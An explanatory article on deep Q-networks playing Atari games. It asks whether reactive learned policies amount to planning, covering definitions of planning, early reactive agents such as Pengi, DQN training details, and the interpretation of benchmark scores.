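# Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games, and whether reactive learned policies can support deliberation

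## What is the difference between reacting and deliberating?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) chooses the actions or supplies the estimates used to choose them. In 2015, researchers at the company DeepMind reported that a program of this kind, the deep Q-network, had learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. It chose each move with one pass through a small network, without looking ahead. It did well in games where quick responses suffice, but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

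Learning from reward can produce good reflexes, but those results left open whether it can also produce deliberation. An agent deliberates when it works out where several courses of action would lead and acts on the answer. Researchers disagree about what would settle the question, partly because they use the word "planning" in different ways.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program or a robot. Everything it deals with is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and takes an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The state is the full situation of the environment, including facts the observation may leave out. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a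 number, such as the points just scored. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action.

A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, which sometimes means passing up a reward that is available now. To put early and late rewards on one scale, researchers multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. The factor usually lies a little below 1. If r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on, the discounted return is

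G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

Suppose a player stands at a junction. Turning left picks up a coin worth 1 point and ends the game. Turning right and then moving along a corridor earn nothing, but the third move opens a chest worth 5 points and ends the game. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value of turning left is 1 and the Q-value of turning right is 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 5), or 4.05, so the player should turn right. With γ at 0.4, the Q-value of turning right falls to 0.16 × 5, or 0.8, so the player should turn left.

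An agent can arrive at 4.05 without a map of the corridor. It starts with a table of Q-values, all zero, and wanders. When it first opens the chest, it raises its estimate for that final move towards 5. On a later run, it makes the move before that one and reaches a place where the best available move is now worth about 5, so it raises its estimate for the earlier move towards 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. After more runs, the estimate for turning right at the junction, one step earlier still, settles near 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05.

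### Three distinctions that people run together

At the junction, the trained agent looks up two numbers and turns right because 4.05 is larger than 1. The chest affects its choice, but nothing in the calculation refers to a chest or a corridor. This is a reactive policy, which maps the present or very recent observation to an action with a small, fixed amount of computation and without comparing possible futures. Designers, learning or evolution have in effect chosen the actions beforehand. *Agents That Plan*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes such agents as using more memory in exchange for less computation.

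A different agent at the same junction has a model, a component that predicts what each action leads to. It runs the model forward and finds that left leads to the coin, while right leads through two corridor states to the chest. It calculates on the spot that left is worth 1 and right is worth 4.05, so it turns right. This is decision-time planning, or deliberation, in which the agent forms possible courses of action, judges their predicted consequences and uses those judgments to choose what to do next.

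The two agents behave identically until somebody empties the chest. The reactive agent then keeps turning right until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its old estimate. The planner also keeps going to the empty chest while its model is out of date, but it turns left on its next visit once the model includes the change. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this quick adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning, provided the model is accurate.

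Whether an agent reacts or deliberates is a separate matter from whether it is model-free or model-based. A model-free agent learns from the rewards it experiences and has no component built to predict how the environment will change. A model-based agent has such a component, either supplied by its designers or learned.

When an agent uses its model is a separate question from whether it has one. An agent can use its model only during training, simulating trips overnight and updating its table of Q-values from the results. In the morning, it looks up two Q-values at the junction, just as the model-free agent does. This agent is model-based and planning has improved it, but its finished policy is reactive. Some researchers call this kind of planning background planning, though training-time planning is a plainer name.

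The deep Q-network is model-free and reactive. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model of its game and searches through possible continuations before each move, so it is model-based and plans at decision time. A model-free agent might also deliberate, because "model-free" describes what the designers built in. A large network trained only on reward might still develop some internal means of predicting consequences. Whether that would count as planning depends on the definition.

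### What counts as planning?

On the usual definition, an agent plans when it uses a model to consider possible future situations and chooses a sequence of actions accordingly. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) objected that this definition focuses on a mechanism, explicit look-ahead, rather than its effect, foresight. They asked whether it would make sense to insist that a deep network was not planning if it had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

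They chose to judge agents by behaviour and named three signs:

- A planner should cope with a huge variety of unfamiliar configurations. It can search outwards from whatever position it meets, whereas a simple network has to estimate the value of every possible chess position directly.
- It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of chess are often easier to learn than the value of every position.
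- It should improve when it gets thinking time, that is, extra computation on the same problem before it must act. This ought to matter most where a wrong move is irreversible.

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argued for judging an agent first by its behaviour: "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". The paper separates the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything an agent has perceived so far to its next action, from the agent program that produces those actions. Two very different programs can implement the same function, one by looking up answers and the other by searching for them. By this standard, planning is useful only if it leads to better actions, which it can fail to do. The paper gives the example of a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. On a real machine with limited time,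 a program that merely reacts may be the better design.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that planning-like behaviour does not establish how an agent chooses its actions, since a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour in the puzzles they studied. They defined a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them in deciding what to do. They dropped the requirement for an explicit world model and accepted any method of predicting consequences.

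These definitions can disagree about whether the imitation network plans. Suppose a search program spends a minute on each of several million chess positions, and engineers then train a network to give the same moves in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised planning, because the search is done in advance and the network can then answer quickly many times. On the look-ahead definition, the finished network does not plan, since it has no model and explores no lines of play. The behavioural signs are mixed. The network handles new positions well, but it needed millions of examples, and it cannot use an extra minute because it always runs exactly one pass. On the definition that Bush and colleagues gave, nobody can tell without examining the network's internals. It plans if its successive layers build up candidate lines of play and discard the bad ones, but not if they match patterns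 on the board to moves.

Of the three, the conditions from Bush and colleagues best fit the question about learned policies. A network designed without a model can meet them, but playing well is not enough. They are also the hardest to check, and their wording leaves some room for argument. For example, the stored figure of 4.05 at the junction is itself a prediction about consequences, but the reactive agent has no plan because it has no internal representation of the moves that lead to the chest.

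### Pengi, Brooks's robots and Kirsh's objection

Much of this dispute took place in the late 1980s, over agents built by hand. Until then, most artificial intelligence researchers assumed that sensible activity came from making plans and carrying them out. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) presented a program that engaged in "apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of the world.

Pengi plays Pengo, an arcade game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Penguin and bees can both kick the blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. Spector's *Situated Activity* illustrates Pengi's approach with an escape from a bee. A planner would work out which direction leads away from the nearest bee, run that way until it reached a wall, and then kick through it. Pengi's method uses two separate rules, one for running away when a bee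 gives chase and one for kicking through a wall on running into it. Together the rules produce the same escape, although neither contains the whole sequence.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, worked through a harder scene. The penguin wants to kill a bee, but no ice cube is in line with it. If the penguin kicks one cube to the right, that cube will stop against another, and a second kick will then send it at the bee. A planning program might produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go round to the top, kick it again. Pengi may well do the same four things. It recognises the two-cube arrangement as a reason to walk to the first cube, and from then on it responds to whatever arrangement is in front of it. The planning program makes the final kick because that is the fourth step on its list, whereas Pengi makes it because the cube is now in line with the bee.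 If the bee moves away halfway through, the planner's list is out of date, but Pengi has no list to revise.

Pengi constructs no plan and runs no simulation, so it meets neither the look-ahead definition nor the conditions that Bush and colleagues set, even though an onlooker would think it was planning. The foresight came from the programmers, who knew that this arrangement of cubes was worth walking towards. Agre and Chapman acknowledged that Pengi regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle.

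Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, rejected the label "reactive" for Pengi because the program's visual system keeps some memory, so identical sensor readings do not always lead to the same action. This is a fair objection to calling Pengi a universal plan, a stored rule that gives an action for every possible situation. But Pengi does not compare possible futures, and it still fits the broader definition of a reactive policy, which allows for recent observations. Chapman acknowledged that Pengi could play only one game, did not improve with practice, and failed in some novel situations, and that many tasks do require plans.

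The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of simple control circuits, each of which responded to a few sensor signals. The robots could wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors. When an object loomed ahead, for example, a circuit for stopping would override the others. Such a robot appears to choose among goals, but it never predicts the results of its actions, and it keeps no general map because it can always look again. People often call this approach intelligence without representation. Müller (2007) disputed that description in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, arguing that the robots had as much or as little representation as traditional systems and that their real novelty was the lack of central control.

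Other researchers resisted the movement. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, disputed the claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday human activity. Kirsh's reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), is the most relevant to learned policies because he tried to work out where reacting is enough. Brooks and like-minded roboticists had suggested that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh granted that a startling amount of activity doesn't need them and gave the jigsaw puzzle as an example. The player can tell whether a piece fits by looking closely at the pieces, and doesn't need to look ahead because a correct placement never spoils a later one.

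Kirsh drew two conditions from cases like this. The agent must be able to perceive enough of the present scene to decide what to do, and the actions it chooses this way must not have bad effects that can't be undone. Many ordinary activities fail one or the other. Kirsh's examples included dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one may have to predict, taking precautions against dangers still out of sight, and working out problems such as how many sheets of paper a parcel will need. Even when making tea, pouring and stirring can be done by reflex, but somebody has to think about how many guests are coming and whether there are enough cups.

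Kirsh allowed that a reactive creature could cope where wider considerations matter if it were "pre-tuned to the future". Otherwise it would need some other resource, such as memory, reasoning or advice. For a hand-built robot, pre-tuning meant that a designer had to foresee each situation and wire in a response, and Kirsh doubted that this could cover the range of situations a household robot would meet. Reinforcement learning does the tuning automatically, so the agent learns the value of 4.05 at the junction without a designer supplying it, and that value prepares it for a chest it cannot see. A table can hold such values for a corridor with three moves, but an Atari game has far too many possible screens for any table, so a neural network has to estimate the values, including those for screens it has never encountered.

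## How does a deep Q-network learn to play from pixels and score?

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that takes in the screen and estimates the Q-value of each available action. DeepMind researchers published two versions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the first, which was trained on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the second, which had a larger network and more stable training, and was trained on 49 games.

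Each game had its own network, but all the networks had the same design and training settings. The settings came from informal trials on five of the games, including Pong and Breakout. The agent received the screen images, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left. It was not told what the objects on the screen were or what each action did, such as moving a paddle left.

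### From screen to action

The games ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console and draws 60 frames a second. The agent looks at every fourth frame and picks an action, which the emulator repeats until the next choice, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. This frame skipping lets it play about four times as many games with the same computation, because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network. The one exception for the 2013 agent was Space Invaders, where the researchers used every third frame because the blinking lasers were invisible at every fourth.

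A raw frame is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. The console could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on odd frames and others on even ones. To capture them all, the 2015 program takes the higher value of each pixel from the current frame and the one before. It then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input is a stack of the four latest pictures (84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers), which lets it detect movement.

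Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt the agent and described details that the original paper had mentioned briefly or left out. For example, the four pictures in the stack are the last four the agent looked at, not four consecutive frames, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second.

Three convolutional layers process the stack. Each consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond wherever the patch underneath matches a pattern. Two ordinary layers follow, in which every unit connects to every output of the previous layer. The filter and unit counts below come from the 2015 paper, and the other figures are calculated for a game with 18 actions.

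| Layer | Size | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 1 unit per action | 18 | 9,234 |

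The network has 1,693,362 adjustable numbers, about 95% of them in the 512-unit layer. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering an 8 × 8 patch in all four pictures. Each filter has 256 weights plus one constant, so the layer has 8,224 numbers. Because each filter spans all four pictures, even this layer can respond to movement. Every layer except the last turns negative results into zero; otherwise the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers and a 256-unit layer, with about 680,000 adjustable numbers in total.

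The DQN's output layer gives one Q-value for each valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), so a single pass through the network produces all the Q-values. Some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the screen and needed a separate pass for each action.

The agent then usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. With probability ε, it takes a random one instead, because an agent that always followed its current estimates might never discover that they were wrong. This rule is called ε-greedy. The researchers started training with ε at 1, so every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. They used 0.05 in testing.

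### One update, worked through

The reward is the change in score, but during training the researchers replaced every gain with 1 and every loss with −1. Scores vary widely between games, and this clipping made it easier to use the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, for all of them. It also means the agent gets the same reward for a 10-point prize as for a 1,000-point prize.

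Learning rests on a relation between the Q-values of one state and those of the next. Let s′ be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let a′ stand for any action available there. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. The same rule turned 5 into 4.5 one step back from the chest.

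An untrained network breaks this equation almost everywhere. Training takes a move the agent has really made, works out how far apart the two sides are, and adjusts the weights to bring them closer. If θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

Here E is an average over recorded moves, and γ is 0.99.

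In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Say, for example, that the agent moved the paddle right and broke no brick, and that the network had estimated 2.60 for that action. In the next state, the older weights give 2.80 for moving left, 3.00 for staying put and 2.70 for moving right. The target is the reward of 0 plus 0.99 × 3.00, or 2.97. The error is 0.37, and its square is about 0.14. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error, which might raise the estimate to 2.61. It keeps the change small because it uses the same weights for every other screen.

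If the move had broken a brick, the target would have been 3.97 and the error 1.37. The program would have reduced that error to 1, because it limits errors to between −1 and 1 so that a single large error cannot change the weights too much. If the agent had lost a life, the target would have been the reward alone, because during training the program counts a lost life as the end of the game. Roderick and colleagues found that without this rule, their Breakout agent learned much more slowly at first and their Seaquest agent did significantly worse throughout training.

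The method is model-free because the update requires no prediction of the next screen, which is already on record.

### Why the estimates can run away

Q-learning with a table eventually reaches the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments gradually shrink. This is not guaranteed with a neural network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the problem to a 1997 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, and notes that most research kept to linear approximations for some time afterwards. Parr's lecture slides, *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), describe 20 years of attempts to repeat the success of the backgammon program TD-Gammon. These attempts often ended in bad policies or in weights that went to infinity.

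*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a two-state example from the 1997 work that has a single weight, w. The estimated value of state A is w, and the estimated value of state B is 2w. A leads to B and there are never any rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.99, A's estimate is 1 but its target is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so the learner raises w, say to 1.1. That also raises B's estimate to 2.2 and A's target to 2.18, so the gap between A's estimate and its target grows from 0.98 to 1.08. Frequent updates to B would pull w back towards zero, but if the learner mostly updates A, w grows without limit.

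The DQN combines three methods that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, called the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, in which a single weight serves both states, so a change meant for A also changes B. The second is bootstrapping, which means computing targets from the learner's own estimates. The third is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from moves that another policy made, so some states get fewer corrections than they need. The DQN is off-policy because it estimates the value of always choosing the best action but learns from partly random moves that earlier versions of itself made.

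*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the root cause of divergence is the lack of a fixed objective. In bootstrapping methods, changing the network's weights also changes the targets it is trained to match. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because the correct answers stay fixed during training.

Mnih and colleagues added two causes of instability that come from playing the game. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a run of recent moves gives the network much the same training example many times. The policy also determines its own training data. If moving left has the highest Q-value, most of the data will come from the left side of the screen, and a small change in the Q-values can shift it to the right side. The network may then swing back and forth or settle into a poor policy.

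### Experience replay and the target network

Experience replay addresses the problems in the data. After each decision, the agent stores the input, the action, the reward and the next input as a record. It keeps the latest million records, about 18 hours of play. Every fourth decision, it draws 32 records at random and uses them to update the network. Drawing at random separates neighbouring moves and mixes the behaviour of many past policies in each batch. Each record is used about eight times on average, so the agent learns more from the same amount of play. Before learning starts, the agent plays 50,000 random steps to supply the first records.

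Replay does not remove the deadly triad, and it worsens the off-policy learning part because old records come from old policies. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it can learn from such data.

The target network deals with the moving targets. Successive screens look so similar that raising the estimate for one often raises the estimates for the next, which also raises the target. The program therefore computes targets from a separate copy of the network, whose weights are the θ⁻ in the loss. It keeps this copy fixed for many steps, then replaces it with the current network. *Averaged-DQN* (2016), which reused the 2015 set-up, gives the interval as 10,000 steps. The 2013 algorithm had replay but no separate target network, although its inventors reported no divergence in any of their seven games.

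Freezing the targets does not guarantee stability. In the two-state example, w still diverges, only more slowly. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines how periodic copying can make linear Q-learning converge when the interval between copies is long enough. For deep networks, the best evidence is experimental. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, all using replay. With clipped rewards and a discount of 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, so any larger estimate must be wrong. Estimates passed that limit in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, and much less often in those that used a target network. Many exceeded a million and later came back down, and none grew without bound. Runs with impossible estimates also tended to play worse.

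Mnih and colleagues measured what each component contributed by switching it off. They trained agents for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full length, at three learning rates, and reported the highest average score. Parr's slides give the results in rounded form:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
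| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

On Breakout, an agent with neither replay nor a target network scored 3, barely above the 1.2 that random play averaged in the 2013 experiments. Replay alone raised the score to 241, and adding the target network raised it by another third. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, accordingly described replay as critical to the agent's success. On Seaquest, however, the target network alone scored higher than replay alone, and the two together scored about three times as much as either.

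Later researchers found other ways to keep Q-learning stable. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) dropped both the target network and the large replay memory. Their agent gets varied data by playing many copies of a game at once, and it uses layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. They proved that, under certain assumptions, combining normalisation with a penalty on large weights makes this kind of learning converge. On Atari, the agent was competitive with Rainbow, a stronger descendant of the DQN, and trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same method with batch normalisation on 26 Atari games. Batch normalisation did slightly better than layer normalisation when it was computed from the current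 batch of data, but poorly when it was computed from running averages.

### How much play the training took

Mnih and colleagues reported training for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience. These figures agree only if they counted just the frames on which the agent chose an action. Each choice lasted four frames, so 50 million choices make 200 million emulator frames, or about 38 days at 60 frames a second. Fifty million emulator frames would last less than 10 days. Roderick and colleagues read the figure as 50 million steps of four frames each, trained for that long, and got scores broadly similar to the originals on the three games they tried. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on a later Atari method, uses the terms "training frames" and "game frames" to distinguish the two counts.

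More training did not always improve play. Roderick and colleagues saw Breakout agents average over 400 points and then, after another large round of training, only about 200. Both teams therefore saved the network whenever it achieved a new best test result, and reported the scores of the best saved network.

### What is reactive about the trained agent

Once training ends, the agent no longer needs the replay memory or the target network. Some researchers regard replay as a kind of planning, with stored moves in place of a model, but the DQN uses it only during training. To play, the network maps a fifth of a second of video to a short list of action values. Each pass takes about 9.4 million multiplications, whether the screen shows two paddles and a ball or a maze full of enemies.

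The agent carries no other memory from one decision to the next. A key that disappeared from view a second ago can affect its choice only through something still on the screen. The agent also doesn't simulate possible futures, so it is about as clear a case of a reactive policy as Pengi, although its foresight came from training rather than from programmers.

This foresight can be considerable because a Q-value sums up later rewards. Mnih and colleagues traced the estimates through a rally in Pong, a simple tennis game. While the ball was still approaching the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. As the ball came closer, the value of "up" stayed high, but the value of "down" fell to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point. The agent had learned this in training, where similar screens followed by "down" had led to a lost point and the updates had carried that loss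 back to the earlier screens. It did not have to imagine missing the ball.

In Breakout, the estimates reflected points further in the future. A good player first digs a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out many bricks by itself. The agent learned to do this, and the estimated value of its position rose before it scored the extra points. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through and over 23 afterwards.

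### How far ahead a Q-value reaches

The agent makes 150 decisions in ten seconds of play. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, of an immediate one. A reward one minute away, or 900 decisions, counts for about 0.01%. The weight halves roughly every 4.6 seconds. Frame skipping slows this decline. Without it, at 60 decisions a second and the same discount, a reward ten seconds away would count for only about 0.2%.

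Even 0.01% is enough in principle to decide between two otherwise equal actions, but the network's estimates are not that accurate. Roderick and colleagues pointed out that in Breakout the direction of a bounce doesn't affect the next reward, because the ball will hit some brick either way. The direction matters only for the tunnel, so the actions' Q-values are very close and a small error can reverse their order. An update can even make the estimates more accurate and the play worse. In their example, the true values of two actions are 2 and 3. The network picks the right action if its estimates are 0 and 1, but the wrong one if they are 2 and 1, even though the second pair is closer overall.

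The network also takes time to learn which decisions lead to a distant reward. The targets stay fixed between copies of the target network, so a reward's value moves back only about one decision per copy, except where the network generalises between similar screens. Without generalisation, a reward 10 seconds away would need about 150 copies to affect the value of the decision that led to it. This process can't begin until the agent obtains a reward through random moves or half-trained play.

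## What did the 2015 Atari results show?

Mnih and colleagues tested the agent on 49 games. They trained a separate network on each game and had it play that game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time. Each run began with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so that the agent did not always take over at the same moment.

For comparison, a professional games tester played the same games on the same emulator, without sound and without pausing or saving. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. The human score is the average over those rounds. Each network had played its game for the equivalent of 38 days during training.

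The DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It got more than 75% of the human tester's score on 29 games, which the researchers counted as broadly comparable with the tester, and it beat the tester on 23 of those.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A good score is about 400 in Breakout and many thousands in Seaquest, so raw scores can't be averaged across games. Mnih and colleagues put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

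human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The random player picked a new action ten times a second. In Breakout it averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and the DQN 401.2. The DQN scored 399.5 points more than the random player, and the tester scored 30.1 more. The DQN's margin was 13.27 times the tester's, or 1,327% of it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which describes a revised version of the agent called Double DQN, lists the original scores for all 49 games. These nine run from the highest to the lowest:

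| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Enduro | 0 | 309.6 | 301.8 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
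| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The mean over all 49 games is 241%, but the median is only 93.5%. Without the top three games, the mean would be about 136%. Video Pinball ranks first largely because the tester beat random play by only about 1,000 points there. The median is the better summary, and it puts the DQN slightly below the tester on a typical game.

### Which games suited the agent

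Star Gunner, Robotank and Atlantis, all shooting games, come after the top three, with scores between 450% and 600%. In games like these, points come often, and the player mostly needs to respond well to what is on the screen, for example by moving the paddle under the ball or firing at the nearest ship. Liang, Machado and colleagues suggested in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that the DQN did well in shooting games because its network could easily represent how fast objects were moving and where they would go next.

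The DQN scored below 10% on five games: Asteroids, Frostbite, Gravitar, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that a player may need thousands of actions to earn the first points in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that games demanding "more temporally extended planning strategies" remained a major challenge for all existing agents, and gave Montezuma's Revenge as their example.

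Some low scores may come from the training method, so the whole ranking shouldn't be read as a measure of how much planning each game needs. Asteroids is a shooting game that gives points for every rock the player hits, yet the DQN scored only 7%. The DQN learned from clipped rewards, which count small and large rewards the same, so its training did not quite aim at the score that the researchers reported. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compares Double DQN with a version that learns from unclipped rewards. Neither version looks ahead, but the change raised the score on Centipede from about 5,400 to 49,000 and on Asteroids from about 730 to 2,900. It also lowered the score on Battle Zone from about 31,700 to 8,200.

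### The tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout tunnel is the result that looks most like planning. Mnih and colleagues described it as a "relatively long-term strategy", and Kumaran and Hassabis gave it as an example of "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". The player loses nothing by aiming at one column of bricks, but benefits only once the ball gets through.

A value function can produce this behaviour without look-ahead. Suppose the ball is about to go through a finished tunnel and, after two seconds (30 decisions), will break one brick at each of the next ten decisions. With γ at 0.99, those ten bricks are worth about 7.1 now. If ordinary play would break two bricks in the same period, those two would be worth less than 2. An action that sends the ball into the tunnel should therefore have a much higher Q-value than one that sends it elsewhere.

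The agent learns this difference in stages. During training, the ball sometimes gets behind the wall by luck and a run of rewards follows. The updates first raise the values of screens where the tunnel is open, then those where it is one brick from open, then those where it is half dug. Eventually, when the agent sees a half-dug tunnel, the movement that returns the ball towards it has a slightly higher value than the others.

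The agent doesn't have to remember that it is digging, because the half-dug column is on the screen. Similarly, Pengi makes its final kick because the ice cube is now in line with the bee. "Long-term" fairly describes how far off the rewards are, but the agent doesn't compare a future with a tunnel to a future without one. A person who had never seen a tunnel might think of digging one by imagining where the ball would bounce, whereas the DQN could learn the tunnel's value only after the ball had gone behind the wall many times.

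That also explains why the same learning method could succeed in Breakout and fail in Montezuma's Revenge. A half-trained agent constantly breaks bricks in Breakout and occasionally opens a tunnel. In Montezuma's Revenge, it almost never reaches any reward, so the updates have no value to carry back to earlier states.

### How strong was the human player?

The human score that counts as 100% depends on one person's play after two hours of practice, and later measurements of human play are quite different. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* lists human scores for games of up to 30 minutes. Its human score for Boxing is 12.1 instead of 4.3, which would cut the DQN's result from 1,708% to about 600%. Its human score for Demon Attack is 1,971 instead of 3,401, which would raise the DQN's result from 294% to about 526%.

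In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called the usual reference, a human tester's score, a beginner's score and compared it with human world records, which they found for 58 games. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. An agent that only matched the tester on a game with that record would be about 2% of the way from random play to the record.

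On a scale where the record is 100%, even Rainbow, which far outscored the DQN on the usual scale, had a median of 4.2% and beat the record in only two games. Later agents came much closer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives medians of about 25% to 51% for four of them.

World records are also an imperfect reference, because record holders often played for several hours, whereas the 2015 test stopped after five minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues noted that a good agent never dies in some easy games, such as Atlantis and Enduro, so its score depends almost entirely on how long it may play. An agent could play as well as the record holder minute for minute and still score a small fraction of the record. Even so, "human-level" in the 2015 paper meant comparable to a person who had recently started playing the game, and the results don't support a stronger reading.

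### Could the agent have memorised its moves?

The original Atari console had no source of randomness. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run these games, each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. So a program can score well by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it, without looking at the screen.

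Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the rewards that followed. It repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent's command usually takes effect at once and is rarely more than a frame or two late, but the agent can no longer rely on exact timing. Machado and colleagues trained both programs with and without sticky actions for 50 million frames, and got these average scores:

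| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as the DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score on Space Invaders fell to 148, exactly what random play scored in 2015. The DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that it responds to the screen instead of replaying a memorised sequence, at least on these five games. The do-nothing actions in the 2015 test could not have shown this, because methods like the Brute still do well after them.

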